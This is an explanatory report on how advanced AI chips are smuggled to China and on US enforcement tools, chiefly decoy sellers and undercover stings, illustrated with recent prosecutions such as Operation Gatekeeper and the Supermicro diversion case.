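# Decoy sellers, undercover stings and other enforcement tools against AI chip smuggling

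## How AI chips are smuggled and what US law forbids

AI chips are processors that carry out the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, arguing that they could help the Chinese military and intelligence services. Large numbers have reached China anyway, through front companies, brokers and shipments with false paperwork. American investigators have several ways to pursue this trade. One under discussion is to use decoy sellers, meaning government agents, informants or front companies that pretend to offer restricted chips and gather evidence against anyone who tries to buy them illegally.

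Whether that is sensible depends a lot on who the buyers are, where in the supply chain they buy, and what the law forbids them to do.

### Exports, reexports and transfers

Few buyers want AI chips on their own. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers, often eight to a server, and data centres buy the servers by the rack. The American controls cover both the chips and the servers that contain them.

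The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, for instance from Malaysia to China. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. For example, a data centre in Singapore makes an in-country transfer when it sells its servers to another company there.

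US export controls apply to a chip wherever it is. A Malaysian company that ships Nvidia servers from a Malaysian port to Shenzhen without a licence breaks American law, even if no American takes part. The controls apply even though a factory in Taiwan made the chip, because they also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

### Where a licence is required in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews most license applications for exports to China under a presumption of denial, so in practice it nearly always refuses. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, made an exception for some older chips. BIS now decides case by case on exports to China and Macau of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP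 is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both limits, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them.

Under the exception, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the goods before they leave, and the recipient must screen remote users of the chips. The exception covers only direct exports from the United States. An H200 reexported to China from Malaysia still faces the presumption of denial, so the January rule did little to legalise the usual smuggling routes.

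Whether a licence is needed depends on where the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent are, as well as where the buyer is located. China is in Country Group D:5, the regulations' term for a set of countries under US arms embargo. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in that group or in Macau needs a licence wherever it operates. Some exporters came to doubt this after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued that January. The announcement left people unsure how much of the older law still applied. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, reported on the legal-news site Mondaq, confirmed that the headquarters requirement had applied since November 2023 and was still in force.

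The newest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk in these countries of diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a place, user or use other than the one declared or allowed. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also restores older licence requirements for country groups D:1 and D:4, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An ordinary sale to a German company for use in Germany needs no licence on account of its destination.

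The same rule also restricts renting. Until November a Chinese company could lawfully use banned chips over the internet as long as the chips stayed in, say, a Malaysian data centre. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country with more than 12 million TPP, roughly the output of 760 Nvidia H100s. Recommendation systems for online retailers and social networks are exempt. Renting was a legal substitute for smuggling, so restricting it could push some demand back towards smuggled chips.

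These rules may still change. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of bills for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Committee lawmakers want the bills in the year-end defence package, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

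### From the chip designer to the buyer in China

A typical smuggling chain starts lawfully, with companies that may all be acting in good faith. Nvidia designs the chip, a contract manufacturer makes it, and a server maker builds it into a server and sells that to a distributor or directly to a large customer.

Next, the front company tells the seller that the servers are for its own use, or for a customer in a country where the sale is allowed, and signs papers saying so. A broker works behind the front company, finding chips for a buyer and arranging payment, paperwork or shipping. Once the front company has the servers, a freight forwarder ships them, often through a second or third country, to either a reseller in China or the company that ordered them.

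*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two routes as the most likely for large-scale smuggling, both using front companies. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and reexport them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud-computing business abroad, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip companies, and send on only a portion. The cloud business is much harder to tell from an honest customer because it has a real data centre.

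Documents support parts of this picture. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it also found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts that went through companies without credentials. These numbers are small, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name explicitly.

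Smugglers mostly hide their shipments in crude ways. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarises three American prosecutions in which the government alleges that defendants named intermediaries or uninvolved companies as the final customer and took payment from firms in China not named in the shipping documents. One network allegedly put invented brand labels on the goods and declared them as "adapters". Sellers in China have told reporters about shipments labelled as tea or toys.

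People smuggle AI chips because it is profitable. Smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. In one deal reported in the press, hardware worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Demand is strong because Chinese alternatives have lagged. By CNAS's count, only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

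Resale inside China is the last and most open link in the smuggling chain. Selling export-controlled chips is not a crime there, as Epoch AI points out, so resellers can advertise. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. American investigators cannot arrest these resellers, so their practical targets are the front companies, brokers and forwarders further up the chain, at least when those people are in the United States or in a country willing to help.

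### How many chips

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. The published totals are extrapolations with very wide margins.

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers built a probabilistic model from cases in the press and ran it many times with different assumptions. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

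Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. An H100-equivalent is a unit of processing power, and one B200 counts as more than two. This makes Epoch AI's headline figure hard to compare directly with that of CNAS, which counts chips. Epoch AI's median for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure.

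Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. It first looked at exports, adding up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for smuggling that never came to light, and got a median of about 530,000. It then looked at resellers in China, multiplying their number by the volume each one probably handles, and got about 700,000.

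The agreement between these figures is weaker support than it looks. Epoch AI took much of its reseller model from CNAS, so the two estimates rest partly on the same guess. On the export side, two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is an indictment over servers from Supermicro. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case had been proven when Epoch AI published its estimate. If Megaspeed's missing processors turned out not to have been smuggled, the alleged total would fall by nearly two-fifths.

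The estimate also depends on an uncertain detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. A range this wide can change the estimate several-fold in either direction.

Customs records provide evidence that does not depend on indictments or interviews. In a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is large and involves a country that BIS has since singled out, but it only suggests smuggling, because trade statistics often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as how each country treats goods in transit. It seems almost certain that at least tens of thousands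 of chips are smuggled each year, and more likely than not that hundreds of thousands are. Much of the known volume involves a few very big buyers, although big buyers are also the most likely to be noticed.

### Offences and penalties

Two federal statutes matter most. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS draws its main authority. It makes a willful violation of the export rules a crime and, as enacted, sets a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The same maximum applies to attempts and conspiracies. This is crucial for undercover work because a person who tries to send chips to China without the required licence can be guilty even if no chip leaves the warehouse.

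The second is the smuggling statute, section 554 of the federal criminal code, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. It punishes people who knowingly send goods out of the United States illegally, and people who buy, sell or conceal goods before they are exported, knowing that the export will be illegal.

Many export cases depend on whether the defendant acted "willfully." Courts generally follow Bryan v. United States (1998), a Supreme Court case about unlicensed gun dealing, which held that the defendant must have known the conduct was unlawful but need not have known which rule it broke. People along a smuggling chain differ a great deal in what they know. The server maker may have believed every document it received, and a forwarder may never have asked what was in the crates. Prosecutors therefore emphasize false labels and sham contracts, since people rarely disguise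 a shipment they believe to be legal. A recording of the buyer explaining to an undercover agent why the papers should name Thailand would be more direct evidence that the buyer knew the shipment was illegal.

Civil penalties do not require proof that a violation was willful. Compute Law Blog gives the maximum as $374,474 per violation, but the Act allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value if that is higher, as it usually is for AI servers. CNAS estimated that several of the smuggling deals reported in 2024 could each have brought a penalty of more than $200 million. Sellers also cannot protect themselves by deliberately ignoring signs of smuggling, because the Bureau of Industry and Security forbids them to "self-blind". The bureau has published a list of warning signs, including a customer with no history of buying such chips before October 2022 and a data centre that cannot confirm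 it has the power and cooling to run them.

Four agencies share enforcement. BIS brings the civil cases and has its own criminal investigators. It also carries out end-use checks, visits or inquiries to confirm that exported goods are in the declared place and with the declared recipient. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, investigates smuggling across the border, and the FBI gets involved especially when a foreign government may be behind it. Any of these three can bring evidence to the Justice Department, which alone decides whether to prosecute. When a foreign company is out of reach of American courts, BIS can add it to the Entity List, which restricts what anyone may export to that company. BIS does not have to prove a violation to do this.

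### Stings, decoys and false flags

In a sting, officers or their helpers pose as participants in a crime to gather evidence against those who join it. For example, an agent might pose as a freight forwarder and agree to carry servers that the customer wants to declare as office equipment.

In a decoy-seller operation, someone working for the government offers goods the government has, or pretends to have, to find people who want to buy them illegally. An agent might open a small server dealership, offer H200 machines, and record a customer who orders forty of them for delivery to China without a licence. A decoy buyer looks for dealers who are willing to sell illegally. An informant might ask a real dealer for the same machines, say they are for a laboratory in Beijing, and see whether the dealer agrees to supply them.

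Using a false flag means pretending to have a different nationality, employer or allegiance so that the target misjudges whom they are dealing with. For example, an FBI agent might let a broker believe that the agent works for a Malaysian distributor. Decoy sellers do not need a false flag, since an agent can pose as an unscrupulous American dealer.

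## The proposal to have government agents pose as chip sellers

The clearest published proposal to use decoys against AI chip smuggling is two paragraphs in an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work on AI much smarter than humans. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think such an AI could cause human extinction.

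Under the treaty, anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Some owners would presumably hide their chips, so Scher and colleagues describe eleven ways to find them, including inspections, sales records, satellite images and sting operations. The stings might involve "domestic authorities pretending to sell or purchase AI chips" or infiltrating smuggling networks.

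Scher and colleagues rate stings as very useful for finding hidden clusters of 16 or 100 H100s, but give them no rating for clusters of 1,000 or more. Police can spot a large data centre from the air or trace it through sales records, while a rack of chips in an office leaves much less to find. Purchases of this smaller size cost roughly half a million to three million dollars at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues do not explain how to run a sting or what to charge people with.

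They also want each country to run stings mainly at home, because cross-border operations raise concerns about sovereignty. They doubt that stings would work against a government that is itself hiding chips. American officials would probably also want to catch people who supply China from places like Malaysia and Hong Kong.

### A rare recommendation

It is unclear who first suggested decoys for AI chips. American agents had already posed as sellers to arms and nuclear buyers, but the idea seldom comes up in work on chip smuggling. The leading recommendations on the subject, in two reports from the think tank CNAS (2023 and 2025), do not include stings. The 2023 report proposed a registry of who holds which chips. The 2025 recommendations included extra due diligence by chip companies and a duty to notify BIS of advanced chip exports, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Needs New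 AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025).

Writers on AI treaties have rarely discussed it either. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) discussed ten ways to detect violations, including customs data and financial intelligence, but not stings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that only two, the MIRI draft and the paper by Wasil and colleagues, had any measure for detecting illegal chip trade.

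The apparent lack of American calls for stings doesn't mean much, because think tanks tend to recommend things that need a new law, a new rule or a bigger budget, and federal agents can already run stings. The closest thing to such a call may be Chung (2025), who complains in the online magazine Lawfare that officials investigate and punish violations after the fact instead of uncovering smuggling routes and shell companies in advance. Decoy sellers are one way to find those routes and companies earlier.

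### How a decoy sale would work

An agency first needs a front that buyers will believe. It can set up its own small server dealership or persuade a real dealer to let an agent handle certain inquiries. Using a real dealer's name is quicker and gives the agent a trading history, but the dealer has to keep the secret and accept some risk to its business.

Next, a buyer gets in touch, or the agent answers someone asking around for chips. The Department of Justice describes an approach to a real supplier in its case against three people named Zheng, Kelly and English. In April 2024, prosecutors allege, English tried to order 500 servers containing a controlled chip on behalf of a company in Thailand, and signed a certificate stating that this company was the end user. The deal fell through, as an earlier one had in October 2023. The supplier had the order and the certificate, while investigators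 obtained the defendants' text messages, which allegedly showed them discussing "fake" corporate niceties and the value of the chips in China.

A decoy sale seems most likely to fail at the next step, when the agent has to find out where the chips are going. Prosecutors need evidence that the buyer knew the export was illegal, and a front company exists to hide that from the seller. A buyer who tells an honest dealer that the servers are for Bangkok will, by default, tell a decoy the same thing.

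One solution is for the agent to pose as a crooked dealer who clearly does not care where the servers end up, as long as the paperwork looks right. A buyer may then speak openly about China. But this mainly attracts buyers who are looking for a crooked dealer, and both large-scale smuggling routes that CNAS describes depend on deceiving honest suppliers. The agent also has to let the buyer bring up the illegal part, or the defence will argue entrapment, meaning that the government induced a crime the defendant was not already disposed to commit.

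Alternatively, the agent can play an honest dealer, accept the false certificate, and let other investigators follow the goods. Police call this a controlled delivery. They let an illegal shipment, or a harmless substitute, continue under surveillance to identify whoever receives it. The servers' route then provides the evidence that the buyer did not volunteer. This method works against ordinary front companies, but it takes longer, and an agency that uses real servers might lose them.

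Once the buyer and the agent have agreed on the chip model, quantity, price and delivery, the agent waits for the buyer to act. People in this trade discuss deals that never happen, as the two failed orders show, so prosecutors want to see a deposit, false shipping papers, or a forwarder arriving to collect the chips. A payment also leads investigators to a bank account and whoever controls it. Investigators can then arrest the buyer, seize the money and goods, or stay undercover to see who else appears.

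The main attraction of using decoy sellers is that they could gather evidence earlier. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on using mobile networks to control where chips can run, reports that investigators in recent American cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. In one of these cases, prosecutors in Los Angeles allege that two people exported Nvidia processors from October 2022 to July 2025. A decoy who met them in the first year might have recorded their intentions before most of the chips left the country.

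### Four aims

Officials could use a decoy for at least four reasons, and whether the decoy should pose as a seller or a buyer depends on the reason.

| Aim | Role the agent plays | What the agent needs to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Convict buyers | Seller | Evidence that the buyer knew the export was illegal, and a step towards carrying it out |
| Map a network | Seller, to learn about buyers, forwarders and paymasters; buyer, to learn about suppliers | Names, accounts and addresses, ideally from several deals |
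| Deter others | Seller, to deter buyers; buyer, to deter dealers | A result that the government can publicise |
| Test honest dealers | Buyer | A record of whether the dealer refuses an order with obvious warning signs |

These aims conflict. An arrest after the first order gives prosecutors a defendant but warns everyone that defendant worked with. Mapping a network takes patience and may require letting some deals go ahead. Deterrence requires publicity, after which the same front is useless. An agency that has not decided which aim it wants to pursue will probably make the early arrest, because arrests are easy to count.

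Mapping may be the most valuable of the four, because many people who help with a shipment never sign an order. In its Operation Gatekeeper case, the Department of Justice alleges that a defendant, Yuan, helped recruit people to inspect relabelled processors for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to direct them not to mention that the goods were going to China. An agent posing as the seller in such a deal could meet the inspectors and learn of the logistics company. For very large importers, though, a decoy may add little. Without posing as a supplier, C4ADS has mapped the corporate ownership behind a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips.

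Suppose that one dealer in twenty is a decoy and buyers choose dealers at random. A shell company that makes ten small purchases from ten dealers has a 40 per cent chance of meeting at least one decoy (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while a buyer who makes one large purchase has a 5 per cent chance. Decoys therefore threaten smugglers who buy many small lots much more than those who run a cloud company and order in bulk. Real buyers do not choose at random, however. They go back to dealers who have delivered before, which lowers their risk but also ties them to fewer suppliers and probably higher prices. Data are needed to establish whether real smugglers respond in this way.

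Testing honest dealers is more like sending a teenager into a shop to buy cigarettes. An agent poses as a new customer who shows several of the warning signs on BIS's list. A dealer passes by asking questions and refusing the order, while one who ships anyway may need training, a fine or further investigation. The test is useful even without proof of a criminal state of mind, and a server maker could commission it for its own distributors.

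A decoy buyer can also reach corrupt insiders at a supplier, whom a decoy seller would never meet because they already have chips. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case moved servers through the company's Taiwan office on the way to Chinese customers, and set out dummy servers with false serial numbers before inspections. Because of cases like this, CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* calls for moving enforcement "from the airport gate to the factory floor". Decoy buyers could also approach the Chinese marketplace sellers whom CNAS found, but resale is not a crime in China, so the agents would gather intelligence without being able to arrest anyone.

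### Who would be caught

The chip industry is unusually concentrated, which both helps and hinders a decoy seller. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. New chips enter the market through a few companies, so a stranger who claims to have hundreds of the latest servers must have got them from one of those companies or their distributors. Buyers can check credentials, so a front selling new hardware in quantity would probably need a chip designer or server maker to vouch for it. An agency can more easily do without such help in markets with thousands of producers.

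Nvidia may not cooperate. FDD notes that the company for some time dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and said there was no evidence of any diversion. A supplier also has commercial reasons to hesitate, since customers may not like that an authorised dealer could be a federal agent. But a supplier that helps can direct investigators to inquiries its sales staff found odd. Small dealers and used or older chips look like the easier place to start.

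A more serious objection is that the people caught in a sting may be easy to replace. Fortune (2026) reports that Kelly, a marketing executive from New York, allegedly drafted a pitch in March 2024 to recruit people who could either find buyers for Nvidia processors or find customers in China to act as a fake front company. He allegedly promised millions in profit per order. If prosecutors are right, the front was a role he was trying to recruit someone to fill. Smugglers can also set up a new shell company online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Most of the Chinese chip sellers whom reporters interviewed worked with several distributors, according to CNAS, so losing one would not put them out of business.

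An order for forty eight-chip servers comes to 320 chips, about 0.2 per cent of the 140,000 that CNAS gave as its median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. It would take more than 400 such stings to match that year's traffic, and a frustrated buyer can try another dealer. A small front with no track record could hardly offer a deal as large as the one reportedly handled by one smuggler, for servers containing 2,400 H100s and worth $120 million. Stings would matter more if other measures had already cut the flow. CNAS argued in 2023 that holding smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year would significantly hinder Chinese AI developers, and at that level a single order for forty servers would be a large part of the total.

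So the case for decoy sellers has to rest on whom the first buyer leads to and how much the fear of decoys slows other smugglers, not on the chips kept out of China. The operation is probably not worth the trouble if agents only arrest a front company's director, but it may well be if the deposit leads them to a paymaster who funds a dozen such companies.

### Stings under export law and under a treaty

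The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would change much of this, though they accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

American export law is mainly concerned with where chips go and who gets them. An American company can buy forty H200 servers in Texas and keep them there without breaking any export rule, so a decoy has to establish where the chips are going. Under the treaty, the violation would be keeping a large cluster unreported. A customer who asked a decoy to leave 100 chips out of the sales records would already have revealed the main element of the violation, whether the chips were going to Shanghai or the next town. The treaty would bind governments, so each would still need a domestic law to prosecute individuals, like the one the United States passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

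Small purchases would be harder to police. Owners could keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities as long as they did not combine them, so an agent who sold someone eight chips would have to find out what else that person had. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates that two sets of 16 H100s, linked over an ordinary internet connection and costing about $1.6 million, could within two years exceed the treaty's limit on training a model. Matching the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would take 101 small sites and about $91 million of hardware. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, recommends a chip registry, whistleblower programmes and inspections, backed by procurement and human intelligence, and does not mention stings. But a developer who had to equip 101 sites without attracting attention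 would probably buy from many dealers, and decoy sellers have the best chance of meeting buyers who do that.

The largest difference is who makes the arrests. American agents have no police powers in Shenzhen. Under the treaty, China would have to find and register the clusters on its own territory, and its police could pose as dealers in the marketplaces that resellers use now, so American agents would not need to lure anyone abroad. Stings would also support a wider tracking system. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should follow chips through the supply chain rather than hope to detect secret data centres. That approach fails if people can smuggle chips out of the chain.

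This arrangement only works against private violators. A government with a secret AI project will not run stings against its own buyers, and foreign governments could not safely run them in its place. Scher and colleagues therefore do not mark stings as useful for countries to check on each other. They prefer monitoring the black market for that, which they rate very useful for clusters of 16 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they suggest that countries could share findings from their domestic stings.

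Countries outside the treaty would remain a problem. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It, would oblige members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to prevent dangerous AI development in non-member states. Members might count an undercover chip sale in such a state as a reasonable measure, but the state itself would have no obligation to agree.

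## What undercover work contributed to the chip cases of 2025 and 2026

American prosecutors have brought at least six major AI chip cases since the start of 2025 and appear to have described undercover work in only one, Operation Gatekeeper. None of the six is known to have begun with a decoy seller. The published evidence in the other five is mostly text messages, shipping papers and bank records.

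Agents may have worked undercover in some of those five. A criminal complaint only has to show probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime), and prosecutors often leave informants out to protect them. But only one U.S. chip-smuggling case is publicly known to have involved undercover work, and the smugglers in that case thought the agent was a thief.

### Operation Gatekeeper

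Operation Gatekeeper is an investigation of several people suspected of buying Nvidia chips in the United States and shipping them to China under false descriptions. One of them, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas, pleaded guilty in October 2025, along with his company. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, partly with money wired from China. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* puts the number of chips at more than 7,000 and reports that BIS had seized a falsely described shipment in Atlanta in February 2025.

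The undercover agent became involved that May. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), written by a BIS special agent who worked on the investigation, gives a detailed account. It sets out the case against Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing.

On 10 May, agents interviewed a representative of an American logistics company that stored and forwarded freight for a Chinese firm. The representative said that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse, that 26 more were on the way, and that two "engineers" would come to inspect them on 12 May. An agent who spoke Mandarin went along to the inspection for about an hour. The engineers were covering Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One of them told the agent that this was for export, then said they probably shouldn't discuss it. Agents removed the goods the next day.

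The people waiting for the pallets concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. The agent contacted one of these people through the logistics representative, and the man offered to pay for the goods' release. They settled on $1 million, payable into a Houston bank account that the government had set up. The man also asked for a fictitious invoice to justify the payment and insisted on an inspection before paying. On 27 May, six inspectors opened the boxes while undercover agents watched, and the agent then received confirmation of the $1 million transfer. Three lorries arrived the next morning, but BIS detained the goods, which were worth about $30.3 million and included 91 boards with eight H200s each, or 728 chips.

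The operation looks improvised. Agents had gone to the warehouse to see what was in the boxes, and the smugglers' mistake allowed an agent to act much like a decoy seller, with control of restricted chips that someone wanted to buy. The other side also offered money first, which would help prosecutors rebut a claim of entrapment.

The agent's conversations produced only modest evidence, and the engineer stopped talking as soon as the questions turned to exports. The more damaging statements come from a group chat that the suspects used from 21 May to discuss how to get the pallets back. One of them asked Yuan there to make sure the inspectors did not mention China, and Yuan allegedly replied "Alright." At least four of the six inspectors worked for Yuan's company. Fox dates Yuan's part in the conspiracy from at least the day of that chat, so there might have been no case against Yuan if the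 group had not believed it was dealing with a thief.

Agents also used an informant, an employee of Yuan's company whom they had approached. On 28 May the employee told them that more Nvidia chips were in the company's Virginia office. When one of the suspects asked for the Nvidia labels to be removed, the employee took them off, gave them to the agents, and later sent a photograph of the shipping document. Agents followed the pallet to New Jersey and found it labelled as "contactor controllers". It held 85 A100s worth about $663,000, a small fraction of the warehouse goods. But the employee could report instructions and documents that an outsider posing as a thief would never have seen.

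Some evidence emerged without undercover work. On 3 June, BIS sent a formal detention notice, which revealed that the government had the chips. The suspects then allegedly began to write a cover story. One document listed problems with the story, including that a company in the paperwork was really a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny by BIS.

The events in the warehouse seem to have contributed little to Hsu's guilty plea. Fox describes a Houston buyer, evidently Hsu, whose purchases investigators traced to China through payments and shipping records. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026. In December 2025, Yuan was in custody on a charge of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, was also in custody, charged with conspiring to smuggle goods. Prosecutors accuse Gong of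 directing the relabelling.

### Zheng, Kelly and English

The case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English is the best guide to what a decoy seller would see. The three allegedly approached a real seller with a false story, the seller kept the correspondence, and prosecutors brought charges although no servers were delivered.

Prosecutors say the three began working together in May 2023. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Kelly created a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership" to organise the purchases. In October 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million, in the name of a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed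 a licence for export to China. English certified that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 paid more than $20 million towards the order.

The seller became suspicious over an email while preparing a compliance review, when English asked it to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, that American companies may not sell to businesses with headquarters there, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In early February the chips' manufacturer tried to verify the Thai end user itself, and failed. The sale did not go through.

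English tried again in April 2024, ordering 500 servers with a second Thai company, and this order also failed. By then the seller had explained the rule to English in writing, so English would find it hard to plead ignorance. If the April order rested on the same false basis, as prosecutors allege, an honest seller's warning had produced some of the evidence that a decoy would have sought.

The most direct evidence of what the three knew comes from their messages to each other. In June 2023, Kelly wrote that a supplier wanted more details about English's company, and English answered that he had faked them weeks earlier. In July, Zheng discussed what the chips were worth in China. In March 2024, between the two orders, Kelly drafted the message seeking partners, and Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China. Kelly replied that other people had already heard similar things. Zheng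 answered that they were only talking, so nobody could use it against them as evidence. If the messages are genuine, Zheng was wrong about the law, because conspiring to break the export rules is itself a crime.

The FBI's role is much less clear than the seller's. The Justice Department lists the FBI as one of four agencies on the case, with BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates crimes affecting the US military. It describes text messages "obtained through the investigation" but mentions no decoy, informant or undercover agent. It also does not say how the agencies learned of the scheme or whether the seller reported it.

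Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, almost two years after the second order, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. In May, Gerut reported that Zheng was in custody without bail and that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

Using a decoy in place of the real seller would not have kept any more chips out of China, because both orders failed under ordinary checks. A decoy posing as an honest dealer would also have received much the same evidence, because the buyers discussed China only in a private chat.

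BIS would have gained time if the seller had called it in January 2024, when the email arrived. An agent could have taken over the correspondence, kept the order open, traced the $20 million to whoever supplied it, and still been in place for the second order in April. The agency would not have needed to set up a front, because the buyers already trusted the seller enough to send it the money.

Agents could also have infiltrated the scheme through Kelly's search for partners. Someone who had already heard about the Chinese customers could have become an informant, or introduced an agent as the owner of a possible front company. An agent posing as a partner would have had a much better chance than one posing as a seller of hearing where the servers were meant to go.

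### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The Supermicro case is by far the largest, and prosecutors have not disclosed any undercover work in it. Prosecutors do not name the manufacturer, but the press has identified it as Supermicro, which is not itself a defendant.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the scheme involved two insiders: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office. They allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for that company's own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics company then repacked many of the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went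 there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, more than the $460 million in the Hsu and Lui cases combined.

The defendants had to deceive Supermicro's own compliance staff as well as the government. They allegedly placed thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of machines already sent to China, in the warehouses where the Southeast Asian company claimed to keep its purchases. Supermicro's auditors visited in August 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates a later Commerce Department inspection to December 2025. To prepare some of the same dummies for that inspection, a broker named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and another man allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them and their boxes.

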